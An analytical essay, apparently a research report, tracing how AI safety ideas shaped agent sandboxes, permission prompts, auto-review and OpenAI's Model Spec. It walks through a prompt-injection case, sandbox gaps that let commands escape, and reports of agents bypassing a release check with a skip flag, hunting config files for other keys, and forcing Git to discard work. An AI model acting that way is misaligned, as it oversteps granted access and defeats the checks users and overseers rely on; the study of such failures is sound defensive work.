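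An agent that reads a hostile web page is in the compiler's position. Suppose a user asks an agent with access to his e-mail to summarize a page, and hidden text on the page tells it to forward his latest password-reset message to a stranger. The user has given the agent permission to send e-mail. Whoever wrote the page has no such permission but supplies the instruction, as Tymshare's customer supplied the name BILL. The mail service receives a valid request from the user's agent and sends the message. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection.

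Capabilities would prevent this if the agent had a capability to read that one page but none to send e-mail. They help less if the agent's task is to answer incoming mail, because it then needs to both read and send. Hardy's compiler received the file name in a place reserved for file names, and a programmer knew in advance which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so he could attach the right capability to each. A language model receives both the user's request and the stranger's message as text and works out what to do about them as it runs, so a programmer can't match capabilities to actions in advance in the same way.

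### Confining a program

Saltzer and Schroeder also defined confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing that data. Operating systems have since gained several ways to confine a program.

| Mechanism | Introduced | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| `chroot` (Unix) | Late 1970s | Which part of the file system a program can see |
| Jails (FreeBSD) | 2000 | Files, other processes and network addresses |
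| seccomp (Linux) | 2005 | Which requests a program can make to the core of the operating system |
| Containers (Linux) | 2000s | A group of programs gets its own view of files, processes and the network |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | 2007 | Files, network connections and system services, according to a written profile |
| Landlock (Linux) | 2021 | Files, under limits that a program can impose on itself without an administrator |

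Virtual machines, like the ones Cognition uses for Devin, separate programs more completely and are older than everything in the table. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed IBM's VM/370 among the systems that isolate users from one another.

Any of these mechanisms can confine an agent's shell command just as it would a stranger's spreadsheet macro.

### The sandbox around Claude Code

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents a sandbox for Claude Code as a remedy for approval fatigue. An agent that can work freely inside a boundary needs permission only to cross it. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use, but it doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

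The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is an existing tool that builds a container-like enclosure around a single command. By default, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them. It has no direct connection to the network, so its requests go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each host's name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary modes Claude Code asks the user about each new domain.

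Anthropic argues that an agent's sandbox must restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send out the user's secret keys if it could reach any address, and it could alter the programs that enforce the network limits if it could write to any file. The `ping` attack described earlier should fail inside this sandbox, because `ping` and ordinary address lookups don't use the kind of connection that the sandbox's proxy accepts.

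Anthropic's current documentation describes large gaps in this protection. The sandbox is off by default, doesn't run on native Windows and covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead. Contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a missing component keeps it from starting, unless an administrator has chosen otherwise.

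When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside. The user decides in Manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has bypassed permissions, the command runs without approval. The operating system enforces the sandbox boundary, but the kind of approval that people give too easily can be enough to get a command past it.

Sandboxing limits where damage can happen, but it can also remove a check on what happens inside the sandbox. In the setting Anthropic calls auto-allow, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even in Manual mode. Claude Code's checkpoints can't reverse `rm notes.txt`, the earlier example. If the file is in the project folder, the sandbox allows the deletion and no prompt appears, so a user who never committed the file to Git loses it.

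### The sandbox around Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access, and they can write only to the workspace, which is the current folder plus temporary folders. Within the workspace, Codex's settings and the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history, are read-only. Codex asks before it goes beyond these limits.

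The two sandboxes would treat "clean up old branches" differently. Deleting a local branch changes files in `.git`, and deleting a shared one requires the network, so Codex would have to ask before doing either. Claude Code's sandbox protects only certain files in `.git`, so with auto-allow on, the agent could delete the local branches without asking. The sandbox would stop it only if it tried to reach the shared server and the user hadn't already allowed that address.

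| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Native Windows | None | Restricted Windows accounts or permissions |
| Where commands can write | Project folder, temporary folder, folders the user adds | Current folder and temporary folders |
| Read-only files inside that area | Agent settings, shell startup files, some Git files | Agent settings, the whole `.git` folder |
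| Network | No domains until someone approves them | None |

OpenAI has already replaced some of these parts. On Linux, Codex used Landlock to control file access when Willison (2025) examined it in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, but it now uses bubblewrap. On Windows, OpenAI built a sandbox from older features. The first version relied on access control lists, which record who may use each file. The redesign creates separate Windows accounts for the agent and uses firewall rules to control its network access (InfoQ, 2026). The agent is now another user on a shared computer, the situation Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about.

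For Codex in the cloud, OpenAI also limits permissions by time. During setup, the container can download software and use any secrets the user has stored. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts work.

When Codex opens a folder, it checks whether the folder is under version control. If so, it recommends letting the agent edit files, and if not, it recommends read-only access. Similarly, Anthropic lets auto mode edit project files without consulting the classifier because the user can review those edits in version control. Both companies grant more permission where a mistake is easier to reverse. Reversibility research addresses the same concern, but the products use a simple fact about the folder instead of estimating what an action would make unreachable.

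### Which traditions the developers name

The software itself is the best evidence of where these sandboxes came from. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt and bubblewrap, just as Gemini CLI uses Git to save its checkpoints. If reinforcement learning played a part, it must have been in something other than the enforcement mechanism, such as the decision to use a sandbox.

OpenAI (2026) gives more evidence in an account, written for security teams, of how its own staff use Codex. The account is organized around access, approval, network policy and records of what the agent did. OpenAI's configuration allows connections to its own sites and a Microsoft login page, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex may run some harmless commands, such as one that displays a pull request, outside the sandbox without asking. Administrators can impose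 settings that individual users can't override. These methods are familiar to companies that manage employees' laptops, and OpenAI doesn't mention impact measures or safe exploration.

OpenAI describes one shortcoming of ordinary security tools, which is that they record that a process started or a file changed, but not why. OpenAI therefore also logs the user's request, each approval decision and the results of tool calls. When a security alert concerns Codex, another AI agent reads these logs and helps the security team tell expected behavior from honest mistakes and real threats.

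David Dworken co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 post on sandboxing and appears in the acknowledgments of its post on auto mode, so ideas from alignment research could have influenced the sandbox too. But Anthropic said it built the sandbox to address prompt injection and approval fatigue.

### A program that chooses its own means

Even if this history is right, sandboxing and least privilege may not suit language-model agents. Security engineers usually picture an intruder who has no permission to be on the machine, or a program that does only what its code tells it to. An agent has the user's permission to be there, but it decides for itself how to carry out the task.

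Some of the sources support that doubt. Saltzer and Schroeder excluded mechanisms that only prevent mistakes, because a user could bypass them on purpose. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the documentation, lists the dangers the sandbox limits: malicious packages, compromised scripts, prompt injection and attacks that trick the user. It doesn't list an agent that misjudges what its user wants.

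However, security engineers always worried about more than outsiders. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication for a shared computer was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user, and Hardy's customer may not even have meant any harm. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that the study of protection began with attempts to make shared machines reliable. People wrote their own programs, and the operating system had to contain them without knowing what they would do.

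The objection is stronger when it concerns the difference between a mistake and an attack. Saltzer and Schroeder thought careful design could make accidentally bypassing a safeguard as unlikely as one wished, but they warned against relying on the same safeguard to stop someone who was trying to get past it. A blocked agent may try to get past a safeguard without any hostile purpose. Anthropic describes one that ran a command to release software, failed a preliminary check, and reran the command with a flag that skipped the check. Another lacked a valid credential, so it searched the computer's settings and configuration files for other keys. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

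This changes which safeguards a developer can rely on. Git's refusal to discard uncommitted work usually protects a person, who will stop and think about the warning. It didn't protect the engineer at Mergify, whose agent used the flag that overrides it. Developers have to assume that an agent may deliberately bypass many everyday warnings and checks, even when nobody is attacking. Security engineers already know how to build barriers against programs that do this, which is a reason to use their methods.

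Someone still has to decide where to put these barriers. A sandbox with no route to the production database protects that database whatever the agent's reason for acting. But an agent whose task involves changing the database needs access to it, and the sandbox can't distinguish the change the user wanted from one that destroys the customer records. Similarly, a barrier can't protect the vase in the robot example if the robot has to work in the same room.

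### What developers changed for agents

The permissions an agent needs for a task often become clear only after the task has started. Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that a system becomes much more complicated when programs can request changes to their own permissions while running.

Claude Code's auto mode handles network access one command at a time. To install a package, for example, the agent attaches to the command a list of the hosts the command needs, such as `registry.npmjs.org`. The classifier reviews the command and the list together. If it approves them, that command can reach those hosts while it runs, but the next command needs its own list. This is somewhat like Hardy's remedy, in that permission is tied to the specific request that needs it. But in Hardy's remedy the customer supplies the permission, whereas here the agent proposes its own permissions and a second model decides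 whether to grant them.

*Progent*, a research system from 2025, also controls individual actions. Kovalenko and Redchych describe it as a policy language, enforced from outside the model, that grants each tool call the least privilege it needs. They also mention more recent work that attaches capability labels to tools offered through the Model Context Protocol. Rules for individual tool calls can be more precise than a sandbox around a whole process. For example, a rule could let a calendar tool move one meeting but not delete others. Somebody still has to write the rule, or generate it from the user's request, before the call.

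Developers also had to keep credentials away from the agent, since a model that can read a key can be tricked into repeating it. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's GitHub credential stays outside the agent's sandbox, which contains only a limited substitute that works with a proxy and nothing else. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks each request, for example that the agent is pushing only to the branch chosen for the session, then adds the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

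In Git, deleting a branch on a server is a kind of push. This proxy should therefore stop the agent from deleting colleagues' branches while still letting it use the server. A sandbox that only allows or blocks the server's address can't do both. The proxy is also close to a capability, because the substitute credential covers one specific thing. But an agent restricted in this way couldn't clean up the shared branches even if the developer had wanted it to.

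On the user's own machine, Claude Code can instead give commands a placeholder for a key. The proxy replaces it with the real key in requests to hosts that the user has approved. An attacker who gets the agent to reveal the key receives only the placeholder. But the agent can still use the real key at those hosts, so the placeholder doesn't prevent a badly judged deletion.

An agent also reads its settings from text files, often in the folder where it is working. If it could edit them, it could give itself wider permissions for the next session. Both companies' sandboxes therefore make these files read-only, even in folders where the agent can change everything else.

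The largest change is who decides when an agent may leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) introduced a separate agent that can take the user's place at the boundary of Codex's sandbox. It reviews only actions that already need approval, checking for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive changes. It rejects critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run. The work appeared on OpenAI's alignment blog, so alignment researchers probably helped build the reviewer, but Seatbelt, bubblewrap and seccomp enforce the sandbox boundary.

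## Did the theory shape what developers tell and train their models to do?

Undo, approval prompts, sandboxes and narrow permissions mostly work from outside the model. Developers also write descriptions of how the model itself should act and train it to follow them. Impact-measure research could have influenced this work even if nobody ever ran its algorithms, because developers can put an idea into written guidance without using the mathematics behind it.

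### One citation in a white paper

The clearest trace of such influence is in the white paper on governing agents that OpenAI published in December 2023, about a year before it released Operator. The paper proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, one of which covers how an agent should behave by default when the user hasn't given instructions. Users won't spell out every preference when they ask for help, so the agent needs some background assumptions, for example that users would rather it didn't spend their money. In the paper's example of an agent without such assumptions, a user outside Japan asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund.

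OpenAI suggests in its white paper that an agent that knows nothing about a particular user should "err toward actions that are the least disruptive ones possible" while still achieving its goal. The sentence cites a 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues on future tasks, in which an agent earns extra reward for leaving later tasks possible. None of the white paper's 62 other references is about penalizing side effects.

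The citation is fairly good evidence that the theory influenced developers' advice, because it is attached to one specific piece of it. The choice of paper strengthens that evidence a little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is far better known and would have served as a respectable reference for caution, but it isn't in the list, so whoever added the future-tasks paper probably knew the narrower literature.

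However, OpenAI introduces the same advice as a "common-sense heuristic". The text doesn't show whether OpenAI took the idea from the research or already had it and looked for a paper that supported it. In either case, someone writing guidance for developers knew of this theory and thought it relevant. Nobody has shown the same for Claude Code's checkpoints or Codex's sandbox.

The advice is also not quite the method. An impact measure subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward, so the agent trades disruption against speed. OpenAI's advice puts the goal first and uses disruption only to choose among the ways of reaching it. The white paper contains no formula, but the advice amounts to this:

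$$\text{choose the plan } p \text{ with the smallest } d(p)\text{, among plans that achieve the goal}$$

Here $d(p)$ is how much plan $p$ disrupts. In the earlier room with the vase, the shortcut earned 45 points, the longer route earned 43, and the penalty for breaking the vase was half the penalty weight. An agent with a weight of 10 takes the longer route, because 43 is more than $45-5=40$. If the longer route earned only 25, the same agent would break the vase. An agent that followed OpenAI's advice exactly would spare the vase in both cases, even if the detour took all day. It would also make the omelette no matter how many options it lost by breaking the eggs, because there is no other way to make one.

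So the advice needs no penalty weight, the number designers had most trouble choosing, but it also sets no limit on how much effort an agent should put into avoiding a trivial disruption. OpenAI presumably expected a language model to apply the advice with some sense of proportion, and said that users should often be able to overrule such defaults.

### What else the white paper cites

The sources for the paper's other advice come from several fields.

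| Advice | Field of the work cited |
|---|---|
| Prefer the least disruptive action that achieves the goal | Reinforcement learning (side effects) |
| Make agents aware that they may have misunderstood the goal | AI safety |
| Ask the user when the answer could change what the agent does | Reinforcement learning (assistance) |
| Require a person to approve high-stakes actions | Law |
| Beware of approvals that people must give quickly | Philosophy |
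| Forbid some actions entirely | Security |
| Have a second model check the agent's reasoning and actions | Machine learning |
| Confine the agent in a sandbox | None |
| Make actions that people review only afterwards easier to reverse | None |
| Prepare a fallback in case someone stops the agent midway | None |

The second and third rows show a theoretical influence that has little to do with impact measures. For both, OpenAI cites Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and two papers on what researchers call assistance. In one of these, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, a robot and a person work toward the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does and says. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had similarly listed uncertainty about the reward among the possible remedies for side effects.

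On this approach, an agent should ask a question only if the answer would change what it does. Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent can't tell whether that includes shared branches on the server. If the server has no old branches, both readings lead to the same commands, and a question would waste the developer's time. If it has twelve, the agent should ask. An ordinary confirmation dialog can't make this distinction, because it appears before every deletion or none.

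Assistance research and impact measures are closely related. Dylan Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote *Conservative Agency*, and Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote both assistance papers, also co-wrote the 2012 paper on safe exploration that used a Mars rover. OpenAI cited these researchers for their work on learning what people want, not for their work on preventing lasting damage.

Even so, assistance research did not necessarily produce the confirmations in OpenAI's agents. Operator was supposed to ask before completing a purchase even when the user had clearly requested it, because a payment can do harm and is hard to reverse. An agent from the assistance papers would have no reason to ask if it was sure what the user wanted. Operator's rule is closer to a confirmation dialog that the model has learned to produce.

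OpenAI cites a law article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, on people who supervise automated decisions, when it discusses the approval of important actions. OpenAI's example is an irreversible large financial transaction, which a user may not want to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. It cites a philosophy article on the danger of hurried approvals and a report from the security firm Trail of Bits on ruling out some actions altogether. OpenAI also thanks Rebecca Crootof for comments on the draft, but does not thank any of the five people who wrote the future-tasks paper.

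Several of the uncited practices have obvious engineering precedents. OpenAI describes an agent that is scheduling a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when someone shuts it down. The agent should have prepared a script in advance to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. This is a compensating action like those in Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 work on sagas, except that the trigger is the loss of the agent itself. OpenAI doesn't mention sagas, and it doesn't cite Saltzer and Schroeder when it discusses limits on what an agent can do. Judging the paper's origins by its bibliography alone would therefore underrate software engineering, because most engineers no longer think to credit the field's older ideas.

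### Side effects in the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 has a section called "Control and communicate side effects", in which OpenAI asks its models to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action in proportion to its purpose. OpenAI gives the section its highest level of authority, called root, so no user or outside developer can override it.

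Under OpenAI's two principles, the model should tailor its actions narrowly to the objective and avoid bad surprises, meaning lasting harm from an action that the user may not have meant to allow. It should prefer approaches that it can easily reverse and that cause little disruption to the user and other people. OpenAI also prefers changes that the model can undo itself to ones that the user would have to sort out.

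Sometimes an irreversible step is unavoidable. The model should then prepare for the possibility that its plan fails or that a crash or a stop request interrupts it. OpenAI lists several ways to do this:

- back up the current state before the irreversible step;
- carry out a successful dry run first;
- record what it did and how someone could reverse or limit the effects;
- keep its work easy for authorized people to follow and interrupt.

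An operations engineer would recognize nearly everything on this list. A backup is a checkpoint, and Terraform offers a dry run before it changes a company's servers. Nothing on the list comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent would more typically learn to avoid irreversible steps or practice recovering from them.

OpenAI illustrates the section with a user who asks the assistant to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and delete six months of old promotional e-mail. In the good response, the assistant offers to show him the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them. In the bad one, it starts deleting immediately. The good response combines an approval prompt with a reversible alternative to deletion, and it tells the user about the substitution, since he would otherwise think the messages had been deleted.

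One instruction, which matters mainly to researchers, is that the model should behave as though its side effects were real even if it is probably in a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. If a model took more or less care in tests than in real work, the tests would overstate or understate its safety.

### A scope of work

The preceding section of OpenAI's document requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the assistant both understand. The scope covers which parts of a task the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. It can come from a conversation or from the product, as when a user turns on a setting that applies code changes automatically.

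In OpenAI's example, a user wants to book a business trip from San Francisco to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes its limits: flights on two given dates, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, local transport and a total of $4,000, with everything booked within 24 hours. If the remaining hotels would bring the total to $4,300, the assistant must ask for a wider scope before going ahead, even if it is confident that the user would rather pay the extra $300 than stay across town. OpenAI allows no exception for actions that seem to be in the user's interest.

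OpenAI says this approach "mirrors the principle of least privilege and capability-based security", the only intellectual precedent named in either section. The writers clearly had security engineering in mind when they explained the rule, though saying that it mirrors those ideas isn't quite saying that it came from them. They also compared the rule to a consulting firm's scope of work. They cite no research on impact measures, safe exploration or security.

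OpenAI also warns that too narrow a scope would cause approval fatigue, because the user would have to confirm trivial actions. A good scope should settle the most important uncertainties at the start so that the assistant interrupts less often later.

The instruction differs from a capability because nothing outside the model enforces it. Hardy's compiler couldn't have opened the billing file without a ticket for it, but an assistant with access to the user's saved travel account can spend $4,300, and only its training stops it. OpenAI seems aware of this, and recommends recording each scope in structured fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce it. Refusing any payment above `max_cost` would bring the instruction much closer to least privilege. The rule that the assistant must observe the limit would still be useful for terms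 that a program can't easily check, such as whether a hotel is near Canary Wharf.

### How the sections came about

Neither section was there from the beginning. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, published in May 2024, dealt mostly with conversation. Its closest equivalent is a rule that the assistant, when editing text, should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. This is a rule against side effects in the AI safety sense, although breaking it would likely cause nothing worse than a small unwanted edit.

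The draft also said the assistant should, by default, avoid clarifying questions and carry on despite some ambiguity when a program rather than a person would read the output. That makes sense for a request to write a short function, but it could be disastrous for an agent with access to a mailbox. By October 2025, OpenAI's advice was nearly the opposite, that an agent should err on the side of caution when unsure of the user's goals.

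OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the two sections to 12 September 2025 and link them to "the release of ChatGPT Agent and related research", without specifying the research. The notes list two substantial revisions after October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to either section. The timing suggests that the product prompted the rules. OpenAI had known about the research since at least 2023 but wrote the idea into its instructions only once it was selling an agent that could send e-mail and spend money.

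The white paper may well be part of the unnamed research, because several of its ideas reappear:

| White paper, 2023 | Model Spec, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Prefer the least disruptive actions | Prefer minimally disruptive approaches |
| Make agents time out until a person reauthorizes them | Give every scope a shutdown timer |
| Prepare a fallback for an agent that someone stops midway | Prepare for failure or an abrupt shutdown |
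| Let the user shut down every sub-agent too | Bind sub-agents to the same scope and to stop requests |

Four such matches are harder to put down to chance than one, especially within a single company. One would mean little, since anyone who thinks about agents will want to be able to stop them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes much of the writing as "translation", which means making existing work on behavior, safety and policy simpler and more consistent. Dozens of employees have contributed text. David Robinson, who co-wrote the white paper, is very probably the same David Robinson who reviewed the company's 2026 tests of the Model Spec.

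This makes it plausible that the 2020 paper indirectly influenced the instructions for a shipped model. The white paper cites the research, but its link to the Model Spec is inferred from their similar content. The idea passed along was a preference for causing little disruption. By 2025 the guidance also included backups and dry runs, which could not have come from the 2020 paper.

### An aim without a formula

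Neither the white paper nor the two sections of the Model Spec contain a baseline, a measure of distance from it, a penalty weight, or any instruction to estimate which states an agent could still reach.

OpenAI's Model Spec instead uses the task as its comparison, and says the model should avoid "additional external impacts", meaning effects beyond those the objective needs. Relative reachability penalizes every lost option, including those the user wanted to lose. If a user asks an agent to permanently delete 200 old advertisements, the penalty is the same as for deleting 200 personal letters, provided that both make equally many states unreachable. Under the Model Spec, deleting the advertisements is the task itself. The model may suggest archiving them, but once the user has understood and insisted, nothing in the section requires the model to keep them.

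This also avoids the problem researchers had with baselines. The agent in the sushi restaurant took the dish off the belt because its penalty would rise if the customer ate it. OpenAI's rule covers the consequences of the assistant's own actions, so it gives the assistant no reason to stop a colleague from deleting a file. Other rules in the Model Spec forbid that kind of interference. For instance, if a user is in a dispute with a colleague, the assistant may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

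Inaction does appear in one place, where OpenAI tells the model to default to doing nothing if two root-level principles conflict. Researchers used inaction as a standard for measuring harm, whereas OpenAI uses it to resolve such conflicts. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that stopping can be unsafe, as it is for a person carrying a heavy box. OpenAI's advice to prepare for abrupt shutdowns partly addresses this, since an agent that has made a backup can stop more safely.

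The nearest thing to a calculation concerns unclear requests. When the user's goals are uncertain, OpenAI wants the model to act cautiously, "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". Spelled out, that is roughly

$$\text{expected cost}=P(\text{misunderstanding})\times(\text{loss that nobody can restore})$$

Suppose an agent estimates that deleting the shared branches would destroy ten hours of colleagues' work, and that there is a 20 percent chance the developer meant only the local ones. The expected irreversible loss from going ahead is $0.2\times10=2$ hours, while asking would take a minute. If every colleague has a copy, the irreversible loss is close to zero and the case for asking is much weaker.

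Of all the passages in the Model Spec, this one is closest in spirit to the 2020 paper. Both deal with an agent that doesn't know what people will turn out to want and should therefore keep their options open. But the future-tasks method measures how well the agent could still do tasks that may come later, while OpenAI's rule concerns whether the agent has understood the present task. The 20 percent in the example has no counterpart in relative reachability, whose penalty depends only on the state of the world, not on what the user probably meant. Decision theorists, insurers and careful managers all weigh a loss by its probability, so OpenAI could have written the sentence without drawing on reinforcement learning.

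OpenAI uses the section on side effects as its example of a "decision rubric", a list of considerations for gray areas where no single mechanical rule would do. The model should balance these considerations against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly and effectively. This restores the trade-off that the white paper's advice left out, since a model that balances caution against speed won't take a day-long detour to avoid a trivial disruption. But the model strikes this balance by judgment, so there is no number that anyone can inspect or adjust.

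These documents can't show that OpenAI never used an impact measure in training. The company describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", and deliberately leaves out how it trains any particular behavior. The white paper also avoided recommending training methods, on the grounds that they were changing too fast. So the absence of a formula from either text is weaker evidence that the theory went unused than its absence from, for example, a description of how a sandbox works. The documents do establish that OpenAI could state the aim, explain it and give examples of it without using any of the theory's formal tools.

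### The older meaning of "side effect"

Even the aim of minimizing side effects may have come from programming. Programmers spoke of side effects long before AI safety researchers did, and they commonly learn to keep them few and contained, because code that changes things elsewhere is hard to test and predict. A software engineer at OpenAI could have written "minimize side effects" without knowing the AI safety research on the subject.

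The wording of the Model Spec gives this objection considerable support. In its definition of a tool, OpenAI says that some tool calls have side effects that are hard to reverse, such as sending an e-mail. Its examples include buying tickets, changing outside documents, widening permissions and handing work to a sub-agent. OpenAI even notes that producing text uses the user's time and money. A ticket that the user asked for is a side effect only in the programming sense, and OpenAI uses the term the same way when it refers to "acceptable" side effects in the scope of autonomy. Operator's instructions, which Willison reproduced, had used the term this way eight months earlier.

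But the instruction makes sense only if "side effects" has its safety meaning. In the programming sense, a booking is itself a side effect, so a travel assistant that minimized side effects would book nothing. The model has to distinguish the effects that the task requires from those it doesn't, a distinction that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew with the robot and the box. The section also covers disruption to people other than the user, which has little to do with whether code is easy to test. OpenAI seems to have used the programmers' term to name what the model should watch for, and the safety researchers' idea, or one just like it, to decide what the model should do about it.

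The white paper cites Krakovna and colleagues in a sentence that recommends the "least disruptive" actions and doesn't use the term "side effect." Programmers' use of that term therefore doesn't weaken the evidence, which is the citation itself. The Model Spec has no such citation, so its vocabulary can't establish whether the theory influenced it.

### From the document to the model

Instructions affect a model's behavior only if training or some other process applies them. In 2024, OpenAI said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the Model Spec as guidelines for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's responses, the developer trains a second model to predict those judgments, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its responses score well with the second. OpenAI had not yet used the Model Spec itself this way, but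 parts of it came from guidelines that OpenAI had used. The company was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the text.

Reinforcement learning is certainly involved, and in a loose sense the reward can contain a penalty for side effects. If labelers mark down a response that deletes a user's e-mail without asking, the model will get less reward for responses of that kind. Krakovna and colleagues suggested something related in 2018, which was to use human feedback to learn which states of the world matter most. Their feedback would adjust the weights inside a measure of reachability, whereas here the feedback replaces the measure. A labeler looks at what the assistant did and decides whether it was careless, so nobody has to define a baseline.

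The labeler's judgment is limited by what the labeler can see. Someone who reads a conversation about old newsletters can tell that the assistant should have shown the list, but may not notice that a long shell command also removed a folder the project needed. A formula that compared the disk before and after could detect the missing folder, but it would also flag every temporary file that the agent rightly deleted.

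OpenAI acknowledges that its training doesn't always succeed, and says the Model Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead, so a current model may not have learned it yet. A model can also learn to give good answers for reasons that don't hold in new situations. The small models that Kovalenko and Redchych trained to ask for confirmation had this problem with unfamiliar tools.

Public tests give some idea of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short prompts that test 225 of its clauses. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a brief note on what compliance means in that case. It then scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7.

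| Model | Responses that comply |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Part of the improvement comes from testing old models against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. GPT-4o, for example, came out more than a year before the section on side effects. Guo and Wolfe also warn against relying too heavily on the absolute figures, because a prompt about tone counts as much as one about a serious risk.

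For side effects, the tests have a more basic limit because they involve only text. They can show whether a model offers to archive e-mail instead of deleting it, but not what it would do two hours into a task with a real mailbox open. OpenAI measures its models' behavior as agents with separate internal tests. In the text-only tests, a model judges whether a response reads as it should, which is quite unlike the method impact researchers used. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues counted how much the agent had disturbed the green patterns, and the count didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's behavior.

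The Operator tests relate more closely to actions, and they are direct evidence that OpenAI trained a model to avoid hard-to-reverse mistakes. But OpenAI rewarded the model for asking for confirmation and measured success by whether it asked.

### The people who might have carried the idea

Safety researchers may also have brought the theory to the companies where they worked. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which Olah helped found, and Schulman was a co-founder of OpenAI. They probably mentioned the paper's concern with side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase, to colleagues who were building agents.

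The dates are weak evidence that Schulman was the link to the Model Spec. He left OpenAI in August 2024, three months after the first draft appeared without a section on side effects and more than a year before OpenAI added one. The white paper does cite a 2022 paper on testing language models that Amodei and Olah wrote with many others. OpenAI cites it when discussing models that tell users what they want to hear and the risk that an agent might try to preserve itself. Jan Leike, who led the gridworld tests in which agents pushed a box into a corner, worked on a paper about models that criticize their own output, which OpenAI cites in its discussion of monitoring. OpenAI therefore knew the later work of several people who had once studied side effects, but used it for other purposes.

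Richard Ngo is a better candidate than any of the founders. He co-wrote the future-tasks paper and was working at OpenAI when the white paper came out. He could easily have recommended his own paper to a colleague, and most ideas passed on by people leave no more evidence than this. But the white paper neither lists him as an author nor thanks him, and anyone who searched for research on avoiding disruption could have found the future-tasks paper without him.

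## Were the formal methods ever built into products, and if not, why?

OpenAI's guidance for its models states an aim close to the theory's but uses no formula. Impact measures and safe-exploration methods do not appear in the checkpoint documentation for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or Replit Agent, or in OpenAI's account of how its own staff use Codex.

These documents show no shipped use of the formal methods, but they don't rule it out. They cover only five products, a small part of the market, and explain how to operate an agent rather than how the company trained the model inside it. A developer could have added a side-effect penalty to the training reward without disclosing it. A company with a working general measure of side effects would have good reason to advertise it, but also some reason to keep it from competitors.

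### Why the formulas don't fit a file system

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete ten old log files from a project folder of 40 files. One of the other 30 is the only copy of a survey dataset.

Relative reachability averages over every state of the world. If each file is either present or deleted, the folder alone has $2^{40}$ states, about 1.1 trillion, before anyone considers what the files contain. Nobody could list them all, and the average would be misleading even if somebody did. Assume that a deleted file is gone for good. Deleting one log puts half of all the states out of reach, namely those in which that log exists, so the penalty is 0.5. After $k$ deletions it is

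$$d=1-2^{-k}$$

Deleting the ten logs brings the penalty to 0.9990, and deleting the dataset as well would bring it to 0.9995. The dataset is the only loss the user cares about, but deleting it adds just 0.0005 to the penalty, about a thousandth of what deleting the first log added.

Attainable utility preservation can avoid this if the designer chooses suitable auxiliary goals. With one goal for each file, worth 1 as long as the file exists, the penalty is 1/40 for the first deletion and only slightly more for later ones. But the designer has then already decided that files are what matter, and deleting the dataset is still penalized no more than deleting a log. Random goals would avoid that decision, but in SafeLife the agent needed a million steps of training to learn how well it could pursue a single one.

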